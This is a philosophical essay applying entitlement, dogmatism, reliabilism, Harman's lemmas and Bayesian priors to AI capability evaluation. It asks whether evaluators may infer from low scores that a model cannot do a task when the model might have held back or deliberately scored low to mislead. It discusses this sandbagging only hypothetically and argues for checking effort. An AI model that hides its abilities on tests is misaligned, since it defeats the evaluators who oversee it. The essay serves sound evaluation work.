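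But the assumption of effort does not seem to meet the second condition, because entitlement is meant for assumptions that no inquiry could make more secure. The team never checked for effort, though it could have looked for retries in the transcripts, or run the tasks again with different instructions to see whether the score rose. These checks have their own presuppositions, for instance that the logs are complete, but a team usually has better reason to trust its logs than to trust the effort of an unfamiliar model.

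If a clever enough model could fake the signs of effort, every check would need another check, and the assumption of effort might meet the second condition after all. But it would be strange if a model earned more trust by being harder to check. Michael Williams has a related worry that Wright's conditions would let in all kinds of eccentric assumptions. Wright concedes that entitlement needs some way to exclude assumptions about fairies and "mysterious rays".

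Wright also denies that people may assume whatever they like when they have no evidence either way. If an inquiry rests on ad hoc assumptions with "not a jot of evidence" for or against them, he thinks its results have at most conditional credibility. An evaluator could therefore state her conclusion conditionally. Carla has no support for saying that the model cannot do the work, but she can say that if it was trying, it probably cannot.

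### Is entitlement only a practical reason?

A common objection is that entitlement gives people a reason to want to trust something but no reason to think it true. Critics compare it to Pascal's wager, which says a person has reason to believe in God because the reward would be enormous if God exists and little would be lost if not. In *Entitlement and rationality*, Jenkins (2007) considers several ways of showing that entitlement can make acceptance epistemically rational and concludes that none works.

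If evaluators have to deliver their report on Friday, they have a practical reason to assume that the model was trying, but the deadline has no bearing on whether the model was.

Wright replies that a practical reason can also be an epistemic one. He changes Pascal's wager so that the prize is a large reduction in poverty and disease. The reason to believe would then be a moral reason, even though it depends on what the person wants to achieve. By the same logic, a reason to trust something is epistemic if trusting it serves goals such as truth and understanding. He also wonders whether evidence is so different from practical reasons, since it may give people reasons only because they value the truth.

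Wright prefers another reply, that every inquiry rests on some things people accept without evidence. Nobody could inquire into anything without this kind of trust, so he thinks we should not regard it as a lapse. Pedersen (2009), in *Entitlement, value and rationality*, examines a different defence, that trusting an entitlement is a dominant strategy, meaning one that does at least as well as the alternatives however things turn out. Hans Reichenbach defended induction similarly, arguing that if any method of prediction works, induction does. Wright (2014), in *On Epistemic Entitlement II*, finds a prototype of entitlement in Reichenbach's ideas.

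None of these replies covers the assumption of effort. A deadline is not an epistemic goal. People can investigate a model without trusting that it tried, because they can also investigate whether it tried. Trusting it is not a dominant strategy either, because if the model was holding back, a team that checked would do better than one that trusted.

### Coliva's variant

On Annalisa Coliva's variant, the evaluator must assume that the model was trying but needs no justification for doing so. Ben makes this assumption and lacks only support for it, but Coliva doesn't exempt every assumption from justification. As Wright reads her, the exempt ones are part of what rational empirical inquiry is, so asking why it is rational to assume that there is an external world would be like asking why it is right to play chess on a board of 64 squares. Wright doubts this, because if the assumption were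 part of the concept of rational inquiry, it would be hard to see why sceptical arguments trouble anyone who has the concept. Even if Coliva is right about the external world, the assumption that a particular model was trying isn't part of what rational inquiry is, so Ben's hunch needs some other defence.

Whether Carla meets the requirement depends on what it is to assume something. If assuming is an actual attitude, she fails, and so does Dev. But Wright points out that Coliva would then be asking more of young children than a liberal or a defender of entitlement does. She also could not be describing propositional justification, which doesn't require a person to be in any particular state of mind. Coliva is sympathetic to the point about children, and Wright suspects that she may not mean an attitude. But if a person "assumes" whatever her inference relies on, then everyone who concludes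 from a low score that a model cannot do a task assumes that the model was trying, and the requirement no longer distinguishes Ben from Carla.

### Pryor's liberal view

Pryor developed the liberal view to defend a famous argument by G. E. Moore. Moore looked at his hands, said that here were two hands, and concluded that there is an external world. Most philosophers think this begs the question. In *Quel est le problème de l'argument de Moore ?*, the French translation of a 2004 paper, Pryor argues that Moore's experience can justify him in believing that he has hands even if he has no prior reason to believe in an external world. This view about perception is called dogmatism.

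Pryor distinguishes two ways a justification can depend on a proposition. Suppose your brother says his landlord looks shifty, and you conclude the landlord is probably dishonest. Then you learn that your brother has never met the landlord and is annoyed with him about the rent. This weakens your reason for thinking the landlord is dishonest, without giving you any reason to think he is honest. Your justification depends on your brother having seen the landlord, in the sense that evidence that he hadn't would undermine it.

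A conservative treatment says that you needed support for this proposition to begin with, because having reason to believe that the brother had seen his landlord is part of what gives you your justification. A liberal treatment says that you needed no prior support, though evidence against the proposition would undermine your justification. Conservatives and liberals can therefore agree that Carla's conclusion would lose its justification if she learned that the model had given up early, but they disagree about whether it is justified before then. Pryor also allows for theories that require a proposition to be true, whether or not they make either of these demands.

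Pryor thinks different propositions need different treatment. Someone who reads a proof of Pythagoras's theorem has to follow it correctly, but she doesn't need evidence that she is following it, because the proof itself justifies her in believing the theorem. But suppose you parked in Lot 15 and intend to drive home after class. Pryor is conservative about the assumption that nobody has stolen or towed the car. He thinks your intention gives you reason to believe you will drive home only if you have some reason to believe that assumption.

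The assumption that the model was trying is more like the one about the car. Following a proof is part of the reader's own reasoning, but whether the model was trying is a separate fact about the world, and there can be ordinary evidence for or against it. Someone could consistently be a dogmatist about perception and a conservative about effort.

### From perception to test scores

Wright warns that taking a liberal view of every assumption would allow widespread "epistemic irresponsibility". Pryor limits his dogmatism to what a perceptual experience presents by itself, without interpretation or background beliefs. Wright takes this to mean that dogmatism covers a belief only if the person must have misperceived something for it to be false. The belief that an animal is a zebra fails this test, because someone could see every stripe on a skilfully painted mule accurately and still be wrong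 about the animal. Even "that wall is red" fails if the wall may be white and lit by red light. Wright concludes that dogmatism covers little beyond claims such as "here is something that looks like a hand".

If dogmatism is true, an evaluator who sees the number three on a screen might be justified in believing that it is a three, but she has to infer that the model cannot do the work. That inference is much closer to one of Wright's own examples, in which a Geiger counter clicks rapidly and its owner concludes that there is a strong source of radiation nearby. The owner's conclusion depends on the counter's not being faulty, and Wright thinks that a liberal view of cases like this is "surely out of the question". People often trust instruments without checking them, but they usually have some background evidence that such instruments work, so a conservative can approve of their trust.

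Children provide the best argument for liberalism, as they do against inferential internalism. Wright's example is six-year-old Sophie, who sees that her bedroom is untidy but can't even formulate the thought that her eyes might be deceiving her. He considers a reply, similar to the internalists', that people face a higher standard once they are able to see how their evidence might mislead them. If so, adult evaluators, unlike Sophie, must meet that standard.

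Wright also distinguishes having a justification from being in a position to claim one. He imagines a man who believes a stranger and says he has no reason to think the stranger untruthful. Someone asks whether he considers it reasonable to believe strangers when there is no such reason, and he answers that he doesn't need a view about that. Wright finds this answer irresponsible. A liberal could accept the criticism and still say that the man's belief was justified before anyone asked. But this defence is of limited use to evaluators, whose job is usually to claim that their conclusions are justified.

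Evenly balanced evidence is another difficulty for liberals. Wright imagines a trial of a drug that inverts colour vision. Half the volunteers get the drug and half get a placebo, and none of them knows which they got. A volunteer who sees a red-looking wall cannot justifiably conclude that it is red, although she has no more reason to think her vision is abnormal than normal. Similarly, suppose a supplier tells the team that it trained half of its models to give up early but won't say which half. The team can then infer very little from the score about what the model cannot do.

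But a team that knows nothing about effort also has no more reason to believe that the model was trying than that it wasn't. Liberals therefore need to explain why balanced evidence destroys the justification when complete ignorance leaves it intact. Conservatives can easily avoid this problem, because they think both teams lack support for the assumption. A liberal could say that the supplier's message is itself evidence, because it makes low effort a much more serious possibility than before. This is plausible, but only if low effort was unlikely before the message, and a liberal who says it was unlikely seems to be giving the assumption the kind of support she said it didn't need.

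### Williams on defaults and challenges

Michael Williams defends a broader view that does not depend on anything special about perception. On what he calls a default-and-challenge account, people are entitled to their beliefs unless there is good reason to think otherwise, and anyone who challenges a belief needs a reason to do so. Carla therefore does not yet have to answer a colleague who merely asks how she knows that the model was trying. If the colleague adds that the same developer's last model often stopped after one attempt, she has to reply or withdraw her conclusion.

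The account fits the way people normally work. No team could answer every possible complaint in advance, and it seems fair to expect critics to give reasons for theirs. The account also seems to favor Carla and Dev, since no one challenged them.

How much this view helps evaluators depends on whether they can legitimately assume effort by default in this sort of test. Williams holds that the structure of justification varies with the context of an inquiry. Wright has some sympathy for the idea that contexts bring entitlements, but he thinks it needs a theory of why they do. Otherwise, nothing prevents someone from setting up an inquiry that takes the existence of leprechauns for granted. An evaluator cannot make effort a default just by designing a test that depends on it. Something about models, or about tests of this kind, would have to make it reasonable to expect effort, and if something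 does, conservatives will want to count it as support.

### White's probability objection

Roger White argues that liberalism conflicts with the laws of probability. His argument concerns perception but is easily adapted to the team's test. Let E be the proposition that the model scores three, C the proposition that it cannot do the work, and H the proposition that it can do the work but holds back and therefore scores three. P(H | E) is the probability of H given E.

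1. H includes the score of three, so P(E | H) = 1.
2. By Bayes's theorem, P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E), which is P(H) / P(E).
3. P(E) cannot be more than 1, so P(H | E) ≥ P(H).
4. The probability of not-H is 1 minus the probability of H, so P(not-H | E) ≤ P(not-H).
5. If the model cannot do the work, H is false, so C entails not-H. A proposition is never more probable than something it entails, so P(C | E) ≤ P(not-H | E).
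6. From lines 4 and 5, P(C | E) ≤ P(not-H).

The team's confidence after the test that the model cannot do the work should be no higher than its confidence beforehand that the model would not hide an ability in this way. For the score to justify 90% confidence that the model cannot do the work, the team must already have been at least 90% confident that it would not hide an ability in this way. That earlier confidence looks like the prior support that liberals say people can do without. Stephen Schiffer has raised a similar objection, which Wright endorses.

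The argument does not show that the team needs prior support for the assumption that the model was trying. White's inequality covers only H, the possibility that the model hid an ability it had. A model might also give up early and lack the ability, so H can be false even if the model wasn't trying. But H would make the conclusion false, so the result still counts against the view that Carla needed no support at all.

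Nico Silins accepts that people must have independent justification for rejecting possibilities like H, but he denies that their evidence gets its force from it. Anyone who can reach the top shelf of a bookcase can also reach the shelf below it, but she doesn't reach the top shelf by reaching the lower one. Similarly, someone who sees her hands may always have independent reason to think she isn't hallucinating them, while her justification for believing she has hands comes from the experience alone. Silins thus agrees with liberals about where the justification comes from and with conservatives about what else the person must have. His view is a real alternative for perception, where everybody might have the independent justification automatically. It doesn't help Carla, because nothing suggests that everybody automatically has justification for thinking that an untested model won't hide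 its abilities.

Christopher Peacocke replies that belief is more basic than degrees of confidence. On his view, a person may have no attitude in advance about how likely an illusion is, and her experience can then entitle her both to believe what she sees and to infer that she isn't subject to an illusion. Wright answers that if an entitlement to believe something is unrelated to how likely the belief is to be true, it does not address the suspicion that the belief is as likely to be false as true. If it is related, he says, Peacocke has not explained why it is exempt from the laws of probability.

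Other liberals question whether a number can represent complete ignorance. Carla never considered H, so perhaps she had no probability for it that could have been too high. The argument does not describe her state of mind, but if she now wants to put a number on her confidence in "cannot", she has to take some position on H, and she has no evidence to base it on.

### Circular checking

An evaluator who worries about this might look for the missing support in the test itself, but should not be reassured by the argument that the model failed, so it cannot do the task, so it was not holding back. The second step is valid if "holding back" means having an ability and not using it, because a model cannot hold back an ability it doesn't have.

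The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses a similar argument about twins. An observer who knows that Jessica and Jocelyn are indistinguishable sees a girl who looks like Jessica. She concludes that the girl is Jessica, and infers that the girl is not Jocelyn. The girl's looks support the first conclusion only if the observer already has independent reason to think that the girl isn't Jocelyn, so the inference cannot give her that reason. Philosophers call this transmission failure, because her support for "this is Jessica" does not pass to "this is not Jocelyn". If she looked at the girl's passport, her support for the first conclusion would pass to the second.

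Transmission failure means only that the argument did not provide justification for the final conclusion. The observer may still have justification from another source, since she might have seen Jocelyn leave for the airport an hour ago. In a related example from Fred Dretske, a zoo visitor sees some striped animals, concludes that they are zebras, and infers that they are not cleverly disguised mules. She may well have good reason to believe they are not disguised mules, since disguising mules would be expensive and fairly easy to expose. But she didn't learn this by looking, because disguised mules would have looked the same.

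The evaluator's low score is like the stripes, because a model that was holding back could also have produced it. She needs evidence more like the passport, evidence that would probably have been different if the model had been holding back. The retries Ana saw might be such evidence.

Background information can change whether an argument transmits support. Wright imagines a zoo where such frauds are common, but whose owner is so fond of horses and their relatives that the management would never commit a fraud involving them. At that zoo, an animal's looking exactly like a zebra is good evidence that it is not a disguised mule. Similarly, if the team knew that models of this kind always score zero when they hold back, a score of three would itself be evidence that this model had not held back. The team would need to have learned about that pattern from something other than the present test.

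Conservatives can easily explain what is wrong with the circular check. On their view, the score supports "cannot" only if the evaluator already has support for believing that the model was not holding back, so the argument adds nothing new. Liberals have more trouble explaining the problem. If the evaluator needs no prior support and the score justifies "cannot", it is hard to see why she couldn't validly infer that the model was not holding back and be justified in believing that too.

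Pryor accepts this consequence in Moore's case. He thinks that Moore's argument can add to Moore's justification for believing in an external world, and that it seems bad only because it can't persuade someone who doubts its conclusion. Wright replies that the argument also fails to move people who are merely open-minded. The circular check seems to fail in the same way, since a colleague with no opinion about whether the model was holding back would gain nothing from hearing it, even though she has no doubts. Leite takes a middle position, accepting that perception can justify beliefs immediately but rejecting the reasoning that Pryor permits.

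White's inequality shows that the score cannot make not-H more probable, but that alone does not explain why the circular check fails. Wright points out that evidence can lower a person's confidence in something and still give her a reason to believe it. Suppose someone draws one of 21 cards, five of them red, and exactly one of the red cards is an ace. The chance that she has drawn the red ace is 1 in 21. When she learns that her card is red, that chance rises to 1 in 5, so she should be less confident that she doesn't have it. But someone who knew nothing about the cards could learn that the card is one of five reds, only one of them an ace, and would then have a new reason to think it isn't the red ace. The circular check fails because of where its support comes from, which the probabilities alone do not show.

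Repeating the check makes the problem worse. Stewart Cohen described a similar method, known as bootstrapping, by which a person could build a perfect record for an untested source. An evaluator might test 50 models, conclude from each low score that the model cannot do the work, note each time that the test was right, and then declare the test reliable. Wright thinks liberals have a good answer to this, which is that the method could never have recorded a mistake, so its perfect record is not evidence of anything. But this answer addresses only the record, and the evaluator had already gone wrong with the first model, when she treated her own conclusion as confirmation that the test had worked.

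### Verdicts on the five evaluators

The table is based on the assumptions that effort is not an entitlement and, for the sake of argument, that the liberal view extends to test scores. In Coliva's column, assuming something means having an actual attitude toward it.

| Evaluator | Conservative | Coliva's variant | Liberal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Justified | Justified | Justified |
| Ben | Not justified | Makes the assumption, but it is not part of rational inquiry | Justified |
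| Carla | Not justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Dev | Not justified | Not justified | Justified |
| Edith | Not justified | Not justified | Has support, but cannot sensibly rely on it |

Conservatives give Ben no credit for his hunch. They prefer the conclusion of the team member who read the transcripts and never thought about effort, because she has support for the assumption and he has none. If holding the assumption were what mattered, one would expect them to prefer Ben's conclusion.

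Edith is the difficult case for a liberal. She has no evidence that the model held back, so the score should support her conclusion as much as it supports Carla's. But she has wondered whether the model was trying and has not decided, and she can hardly be confident that it cannot do the work while she thinks it may not have tried. The liberal can say that Edith has propositional justification but cannot use it. Carla then does better than Edith because she overlooked a question Edith noticed, and a liberal who finds this uncomfortable has reason not to extend liberalism to test scores.

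Carla and Dev get the same verdict in every column because neither has support for the assumption or doubts about it. Only a theory that also requires the assumption to be true could distinguish between them.

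## The view that the assumption need only be true

The simplest theory on which Carla is justified and Dev is not treats the model's effort as an enabling condition. Process reliabilism, the best-known theory of this general kind, instead requires the evaluator's method to be reliable, and a reliable method can rest on an assumption that is false in a particular case.

### Goldman's reliabilism

In *What Is Justified Belief?*, Goldman (1979) proposes that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. He observes that ways of forming beliefs that people generally think are bad, such as wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation, often lead to error, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to true beliefs. The process need not be perfect, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards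 away has a better justified belief about what it is than someone who glimpses it in the distance.

Inference needs its own condition for justification, because even good reasoning can lead from false beliefs to more false ones. Goldman calls a process conditionally reliable if enough of its conclusions are true when its starting beliefs are true. An inferred belief is justified if the inference is conditionally reliable and the starting beliefs are themselves justified.

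Carla started with the belief that the model scored three, which she got by reading the results. Her conclusion is therefore justified if models that score low on tests like hers usually lack the ability, whether or not she believes that they do. On Pryor's liberal view, she is excused because she has no reason to doubt the model's effort, but on reliabilism she is excused only if her method is reliable. If models often gave up on tasks they could have done, low scores would often lead evaluators to false conclusions, and the method would be unreliable even if no one had noticed.

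Surprisingly, Ben's conclusion fails this theory's clause about inference, because he used "the model was trying" as a premise and got it from a hunch, which is one of Goldman's examples of a bad process. Carla's conclusion passes because she never had the hunch.

### When the method and the assumption come apart

Suppose 100 models get low scores, and evaluators conclude each time that the model cannot do the work. Of the 100, 92 tried and lack the ability, three gave up early but lack it anyway, and five gave up early on work they could have done. The evaluators are right in 95 cases. If that is reliable enough, all 100 conclusions are justified, including the eight where the assumption that the model tried was false.

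Conversely, suppose a developer's models usually hold back on such tests, but the one Carla tested happened to try, so her assumption was true. A reliabilist who judges her method by its record with this developer's models would say that she is not justified, because with them it usually leads to false conclusions. The view that the assumption need only be true implies that she is justified, which seems too generous, because her method is bad and she was lucky on this occasion.

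### Alston on level confusion

An internalist will object that Carla could not explain why anyone should trust her test. William Alston thought that objections like this often involve level confusion, the mistake Huemer accuses Fumerton of making, because a person can be justified in a belief without being justified in believing that she is. In *Level-Confusions in Epistemology*, he calls such confusions "fundamental and pervasive". *What's Wrong with Immediate Knowledge?* makes a related case against Wilfrid Sellars and BonJour, whose arguments Alston finds unconvincing. They argued that beliefs that seem to need no support from other beliefs really depend on a higher-level belief about their own justification.

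Alston defends himself in the same way in *Response to Critics*, which concerns religious experience. Richard Gale had read him as claiming that people can be justified in thinking that Christian mystical practice is reliable. Alston replies that he had not tried to show this. He would be committed to it if justified beliefs always required higher-level justification, but he says someone would first have to argue for that requirement.

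If the test was sound, then, the team may be justified in concluding that the model cannot do the work, even though it has no justification for the further claim that this conclusion is justified, because it never investigated the test. Goldman says something similar about a person who has forgotten the compelling evidence that first led him to a belief. He could not defend the belief if asked, but memory has preserved his justification.

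But Alston's distinction does not refute Fumerton. Fumerton requires a justified belief that the score makes inability probable, and that belief is about models and scores, not about anyone's justification. *Alston's "Epistemic Level Confusion" and Disguised Fideism* objects that the distinction helps rationalists avoid scepticism only by turning them into fideists, people who rest their beliefs on faith. This worry is serious for reason itself, which nobody can check without using it. Carla's trust in her test may also have been a kind of faith, but she could have checked the test.

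### Harman's unstated steps

There is a strong argument that knowledge requires certain unstated assumptions to be true, whatever justification requires. In *Inferencia a la mejor explicación*, the Spanish translation of his article on inference to the best explanation, Harman (1965) calls the intermediate conclusions of an inference "lemmas" and argues that a person does not know the final conclusion if one of its lemmas is false.

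The lemma is explicit in his first example. Harman reads on a noticeboard that the philosopher Stuart Hampshire is giving a paper in Princeton tonight, and infers that Hampshire is giving a paper somewhere tonight. The organisers cancelled the Princeton meeting weeks ago, but nobody took the notice down. By coincidence, Hampshire is giving a paper in New York tonight. Harman's conclusion is justified and true, but it isn't knowledge.

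The same thing can happen with steps that people rarely notice. If a misprint in a reference book accidentally turns a false sentence into a true one, a reader who believes the sentence does not gain knowledge from it. Harman concludes that the inference from the printed words to the fact must include the lemma that the words are there because an expert believed them. Similarly, suppose someone sees a man touch a hot stove and snatch his hand away, and concludes that the hand hurts. If something other than pain caused the movement, the observer does not know that the hand hurts, even if it does.

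Harman explains these cases by saying that people infer the best explanation of what they observe and then draw further conclusions from it. If the reader relied only on a past correlation between what experts write and what is true, it would be hard to see why a misprint should matter when the sentence is true.

An evaluator's inference from outputs has the same structure. Carla's lemma is probably that the model failed because it cannot do the tasks. She could believe this without thinking about effort, just as the observer could believe that pain moved the hand without thinking about muscle spasms. Dev's matching lemma is false even if his model lacks the ability, because the model stopped before its lack of ability made any difference. So even if he is right that it cannot do the work, he doesn't know it.

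Some evaluators also draw conclusions from what a model says about itself. In Harman's account of testimony, we first infer that a witness says something because he believes it, and then that he believes it because he saw it happen. *Inferring and Explaining* quotes Harman on ways this can go wrong, such as the speaker having something to gain or having had a hallucination. An evaluator who accepts a model's statement "I cannot do this" relies on similar steps. These steps are less secure than with a human witness, because it is unclear when a model's statements express anything like a belief about its abilities.

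Harman thinks a warranted inference requires more than true lemmas. The person must also be able to reject the rival explanations. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* doubts that people always consider these rivals. Someone who sees footprints on a beach may conclude that a person walked there, but if asked how he ruled out radioactive decay, he might reply, "What is radioactive decay?" The chapter also notes that scientists sometimes respond to a new rival by saying they should run an experiment to control for it. Carla would probably say the same if someone suggested low effort as an explanation. That would show she could not yet reject this rival, so by Harman's standard her inference was not warranted.

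The evaluator might say that she made no inference about causes and simply relied on the record of low scores. Harman (1973), in *Inference to the Best Explanation*, a selection from his book *Thought*, discusses a similar inference. A doctor says that a patient will get measles, and Harman infers that the patient will, because doctors are normally right about this. He thinks the inference is warranted only if it is sufficiently more plausible that the doctor's skill will make him right this time than that something will make him wrong. For example, the patient might have faked the symptoms, which is much like a model holding back on a test.

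The same selection describes pairs of cases in which a person is equally justified in both but has knowledge in only one. Mary infers from strong but misleading evidence that her friend Nogot owns a Ford, and concludes that one of her friends owns a Ford. She is right only because another friend, Havit, owns one. Harman says she lacks knowledge because her reasoning depended on a false step. One natural way to distinguish Carla from Dev, then, is to say that they are equally justified but only Carla can know.

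### Knowledge from false premises

Some philosophers think Harman's principle is too strict. Murphy (2015), in *Justified Belief from Unjustified Belief*, reports that Ted Warfield and Peter Klein have offered counterexamples to it. In Warfield's best-known case, a speaker counts 53 people in the room and concludes that his 100 handouts will be enough. He counted one person twice, so there are 52. His premise is false, but he surely knows that he has enough handouts.

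Critics can reply that his knowledge comes from a nearby truth that he also believes, such as that there are roughly 53 people in the room. Whoever is right, the mistake is harmless because the truth supports the conclusion just as well. An evaluator can also make harmless mistakes. If she assumed that the model tried on all 97 failed tasks and it tried on 95, she may still know that it cannot do the work. But if the model gave up on every task, no nearby truth about its effort would support her conclusion, so cases of harmless error don't help Dev.

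Murphy argues for a different exception, in which the premise is unjustified. Fred has at least 20 meetings a week and remembers that he is meeting Mary next Wednesday at noon. He knows that his memory for days and times is poor, so this belief is unjustified. But when he is wrong about a midweek meeting, he is often off by just one day, and he is very good at remembering the right week. Murphy argues that Fred can therefore justifiably infer that he is meeting Mary sometime next week. Murphy also gives the example of a fifteen-year-old speedometer that nobody has ever recalibrated. A driver should not rely on it to believe that he is doing exactly 78 miles an hour, but he can still infer that he is exceeding the limit of 65.

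Goldman's clause about inference implies that Fred's conclusion is unjustified, because it came from an unjustified belief. Murphy replies that Goldman gives no argument for this part of the clause, and that the whole process, from memory to the belief about the week, is reliable.

Fred knows that he is good with weeks. In a variant that Murphy calls EARLY FRED, he has only just started making such inferences and has no view about how good he is at them. Murphy says that externalists will still count his conclusion as justified. Carla is in nearly the same position, because her method also works and she has never considered whether it does. However, the variant shows only what externalists are committed to. An internalist who thinks that Carla needs a view about her method will say the same about early Fred.

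Murphy's argument helps Ben less than it helps Fred. Fred's conclusion can still hold when he makes his usual errors, since a meeting on Tuesday is also next week. But if Ben's hunch is wrong and the model wasn't trying, he loses his reason for thinking that the low score shows inability.

### Two teams with the same record

Two teams could have identical transcripts even though only the first team's model tried on the test. It seems wrong to call only the first team justified when both treated the same evidence with equal care.

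This resembles a standard objection to reliabilism, the new evil demon problem. In it, someone has experiences that exactly match yours, but a demon makes nearly all her perceptual beliefs false. Her perception is unreliable, so reliabilism seems to imply that her beliefs are unjustified, but most people think they are as justified as yours. Internalists can easily explain why. On John Pollock's version of internalism, which Feldman and Conee quote in *Internalism Defended*, only a person's internal states matter to whether her beliefs are justified, and the victim's internal states match yours.

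A reliabilist can agree that the two teams are equally justified if the second team's model was an exception. Goldman decides, with some hesitation, that a belief-forming process includes only events inside the believer's nervous system. The model is outside that process, so both teams used the same process, and a single misleading model hardly affects its reliability. The objection still applies if every model the second team tests is holding back, because the team's inferences will then usually be wrong.

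Goldman discusses the reverse case, in which a benevolent demon makes wishful thinking come true, and he isn't sure which response is best. One of his suggestions is that a process should count as reliable if it works in environments that nobody has manipulated to agree or conflict with people's beliefs. The demon's victim would still be justified under this standard, but it gives odd results for evaluators. A team could be justified in its conclusions if its models deliberately scored low to mislead it, since its environment was manipulated, but not if they gave up because of a quirk of their training. Evaluators who want to detect deception could hardly accept this standard, because it ignores deception.

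Goldman also suggests that beliefs held in imaginary worlds are justified if they come from processes that are reliable in our world. On this view too, the demon's victim is justified, because the victim's perception works like ours. A real team whose models kept holding back would not be justified, because that team's mistakes are part of the method's record in our world. The reliabilist might then say that the team is blameless but unjustified, and that people confuse being blameless with being justified. This is plausible, but it gives up the claim that the two teams are equally justified.

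### The clairvoyant

BonJour's clairvoyant case suggests that a reliable process is not enough to justify a belief, while the evil demon case suggests that it is not necessary. Norman is a reliable clairvoyant, but he has no evidence for or against the existence of clairvoyance or his having it. One day he comes to believe, correctly, that the President is in New York. Intuitively, his belief is not justified. Rabinowitz (2006), in *The Adequacy of Alvin Goldman's Reliabilist Theory of Justified Belief*, takes this to show that reliability is not sufficient for justification.

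Goldman had already added a condition for a similar case. Jones's parents, whom he has excellent reason to trust, tell him falsely that his memories of being seven are almost all mistaken. He keeps believing the memories anyway. His memory is reliable, but his beliefs are unjustified because proper use of the evidence he already has would have led him to give them up. Goldman therefore requires that no other reliable process available to the person would have led them to drop the belief if they had used it too. He means processes such as recalling and assessing old evidence, and does not require people to gather new evidence whenever they could.

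Norman has no evidence like the parents' testimony, so it is less clear that the condition applies to him. Goldman replied in a 1986 book that Norman should have reasoned that if he had such a power, he would probably have noticed signs of it by now. The 1979 paper also suggests a simpler explanation, that we call beliefs justified when they come from processes we believe to be reliable, and hardly anyone believes that clairvoyance is reliable. But this explains people's verdicts without showing that the verdicts are correct, and evaluators could all be wrong about what low scores mean.

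Carla is better placed than Norman because she has a score to point to and he has nothing. A closer parallel to Norman would be an evaluator who glances at one transcript and gets a feeling that the model is incapable. Such feelings of hers are right nine times out of ten, but she doesn't know that. Few people would accept her feeling as a reason to report that the model cannot do the work. If they accept Carla's score, they probably already think that low scores are evidence about ability, and Carla could be expected to believe that too.

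### Which method did the team use?

Reliability is a property of types of process, and every inference belongs to many types, which creates what is called the generality problem. The team's method could be described as "this benchmark on this model", "this benchmark" or "behavioural testing", and each type may have a different track record.

The narrowest description of the method makes the theory trivial. "This benchmark on this model" yields only one conclusion, that this model cannot do the work, so the method is always right if that conclusion is true and always wrong if it is false. A conclusion would then be justified whenever it was true. Goldman recognises that types with a single instance cause this trouble. A broad description such as "behavioural testing" includes driving tests and hearing tests for infants, whose success is little evidence about low scores on the team's 100 tasks.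 Sosa similarly objects to using a type as broad as perception, which can produce unjustified beliefs even if it is reliable overall.

"This benchmark" seems about right, but it may hide differences between models. The same benchmark could have an excellent record with models that usually try and a terrible one with models that don't.

Goldman tentatively suggests that the relevant processes should be able to take in beliefs about any subject. Otherwise, if the Pope were infallible, believing whatever he asserted would be a perfectly reliable process, and Goldman doesn't think the resulting beliefs would be justified. But this restriction would also rule out processes defined by a particular benchmark, leaving something like "inferring inability from failure". That type is so broad that the choice of test would hardly affect whether the team's conclusion was justified.

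The philosopher James Beebe has proposed dividing a type of method further until no division changes how often its conclusions are true. Whether the model was trying clearly affects how often evaluators' conclusions are true, so on his proposal Carla and Dev used different methods after all. But dividing the cases into those with true conclusions and those with false ones makes the biggest difference, so the proposal needs some limit on which divisions count.

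Reliabilists can also use different standards for justification and knowledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* distinguishes global reliability, which is a method's reliability across all or many of its uses, from local reliability, which is its reliability in situations linked to the particular case. Goldman's 1986 book uses both in its account of knowledge. If justification requires only global reliability, Dev can be justified by a method that generally works and still lack knowledge because it failed him here. This distinction explains why both broad and narrow descriptions of the method seem relevant, but it doesn't determine how broad the description should be.

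### Verdicts on the five evaluators

The table assumes that the method is "inferring inability from low scores on tests like this", that this method is reliable, and that the models lack the ability. Its verdicts on justification follow Goldman, and its verdicts on knowledge add Harman's requirement that the lemmas be true.

| Evaluator | Justified? | Knows that the model cannot do the work? |
|---|---|---|
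| Ana | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | No, because he reasoned from a hunch | No |
| Carla | Yes | Yes |
| Dev | Yes | No, because low effort explains the failures |
| Edith | Probably not | No |

Whether Ben's verdict is well founded depends on how much the hunch contributed to it. Goldman allows a belief to have more than one causal history, and only one of them needs to be sound. If the score alone would have convinced Ben, and it helped convince him independently of the hunch, he is as well placed as Carla.

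Applying her own doubt to her conclusion is a process available to Edith but not to Carla. If evidence prompted the doubt, Edith resembles Jones and is unjustified. If nothing prompted it, Goldman's condition applies less clearly, but good reasoning would probably still lead her to suspend judgement about a conclusion that depends on something she is undecided about.

If models of this kind often hold back abilities, however, Carla and Dev would both be unjustified, even though Carla's model was trying. Ana might still be justified, because she relied on the retries as well as the score. If models that retry after errors rarely hold back, her method could be reliable even where Carla's is not.

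## The view that the assumption should be given a probability

Neither Carla nor Edith believes that the model was trying, and so far the question has been whether this disqualifies them. Bayesians would instead ask each of them how probable she thinks it is that the model was trying. In Bayesian epistemology, beliefs come in degrees, or credences, and a rational person's credences obey the rules of probability. An evaluator can therefore assign one probability to the model having tried and another to it not having tried, and average her conclusion over the two possibilities.

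Three hypotheses are enough for the 100-task example:

- U: the model is unable to do the work.
- T: it is able and was trying.
- H: it is able but was holding back.

U covers every model that lacks the ability, including any that also gave up early, because "cannot" is true of all of them. Let E be a poor result, such as three out of 100. By Bayes's theorem:

P(U | E) = P(E | U) × P(U) / [P(E | U) × P(U) + P(E | T) × P(T) + P(E | H) × P(H)]

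The priors P(U), P(T) and P(H) are the probabilities the evaluator gives the hypotheses before she sees the result, and they must add up to 1. The likelihoods P(E | U), P(E | T) and P(E | H) are the probabilities of a poor result if the corresponding hypothesis is true. The sum in square brackets is P(E), the overall probability of a poor result. The posterior P(U | E) is how confident she should be in "cannot" once she has the result.

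Suppose a model that lacks the ability or is holding back is certain to do badly on the test, while one that has the ability and is trying has a 5% chance of doing badly, perhaps because a tool breaks.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of a poor result | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U: unable | 0.60 | 1 | 0.600 | 0.84 |
| T: able and trying | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.015 | 0.02 |
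| H: able but holding back | 0.10 | 1 | 0.100 | 0.14 |

The products add up to 0.715, and dividing each by that total gives its posterior. The same answer can be written as an average over the background assumption. If A is the assumption that the model was not holding back:

P(U | E) = P(U | E, A) × P(A | E) + P(U | E, not-A) × P(not-A | E)

The first term is 0.976 × 0.86, or 0.84. The second is zero, because a model that is holding back an ability must have it.
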